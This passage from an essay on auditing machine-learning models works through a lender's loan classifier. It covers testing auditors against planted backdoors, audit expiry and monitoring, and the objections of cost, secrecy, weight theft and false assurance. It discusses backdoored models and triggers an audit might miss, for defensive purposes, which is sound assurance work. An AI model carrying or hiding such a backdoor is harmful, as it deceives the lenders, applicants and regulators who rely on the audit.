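None of this measures how well the auditors find backdoors, so a separate team tests them on 60 versions of the classifier, 30 with planted backdoors and 30 clean ones trained in the same way. Suppose the auditors find 24 of the 30 backdoors and raise one false alarm. Their estimated sensitivity is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 61 to 92 per cent. If the true sensitivity is only 61 per cent, a clean result on the lender's own model lowers an initial 1 per cent probability of a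 backdoor to about 0.4 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent if the sensitivity is 80 per cent. The team should vary the triggers and include some that it expects the auditors to miss.

Audit findings also need an end date. Brundage and colleagues want assurance to lapse or drop to a lower level automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, and they would check the parts that change faster more often. Auditors might review a company's governance once a year, examine each new model on release, and monitor live behaviour continuously. Aviation and information security already have versions of this rule. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review for AI.

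The lender can use a strict rule because it rarely retrains its model. The audit result expires after a year, or earlier if the lender retrains the model, changes the application form or adds a supplier. Each day a program compares the fingerprint of the deployed model with that of the audited one. This detects any replacement of the model but not a change in the applicants, so the lender also tracks approvals and defaults. A cluster of early defaults among applicants with the same odd combination of entries might be the first sign of a trigger that the auditors missed.

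Finally, the report lists what the auditors did not test, which in this case would include tampering by the lender's own engineers, triggers unlike the planted ones, and attacks that exceed the stated budget.

### Cost, secrecy, theft and false assurance

The first objection is the price. A small lender cannot pay several hundred thousand dollars for an audit, and even a large developer will notice if training takes 19 per cent longer. Brundage and colleagues reply that lower levels are appropriate where a mistaken audit would do less harm. They hope automation will reduce costs, but say auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving. The outlook may be better for small models like the one in the loan example, since retraining them costs little and most of the expense is skilled labour. A lender could still reasonably decide that searching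 for backdoors is not worth the price and pay only for the tests of its form and its data, but the report would then have to list backdoors as untested.

Developers also object that auditors would see trade secrets and personal data. Other industries manage this with separate teams that read a company's confidential files but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a technical solution in which the verifier receives only hashes of the data and weights, and the results of checks on the full files. Those checks run on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of protected evaluations that involved Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it covered only small systems not in commercial use. Secrecy therefore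 justifies controlling access more than refusing it, though the tools for the largest models are still unproven.

Stolen weights would be worse than a leaked document, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors "de facto white-box" access through an interface, or letting them develop tests on a mock model and submit them to be run on the real one. They concede that no one has yet worked out how to make an interface both flexible and secure. Some harmless-looking outputs, such as products of weights and activations, may let someone reconstruct the weights. Alternatively, auditors could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites on similar terms. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater danger than auditors, because rival companies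 regularly try to recruit them. That is plausible for know-how, but every additional person with access to the weights adds some risk, so the company should let auditors use the weights without being able to copy them.

The hardest objection to answer is that audits can give false assurance. Casper and colleagues warn that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public and regulators a reason to stop looking. They make this argument about black-box audits, but it also applies to stronger ones. A customer who hears that a company has a cryptographic proof of its training may assume that the model is safe, even though the proof establishes only which data the model was trained on. A list of untested faults deep in the audit report will not correct that impression. The auditor could instead require the lender to include a fixed sentence in any public mention of the audit, such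 as "The auditors found 24 of 30 planted backdoors in test models and none in this one; this result expires when the model is retrained."
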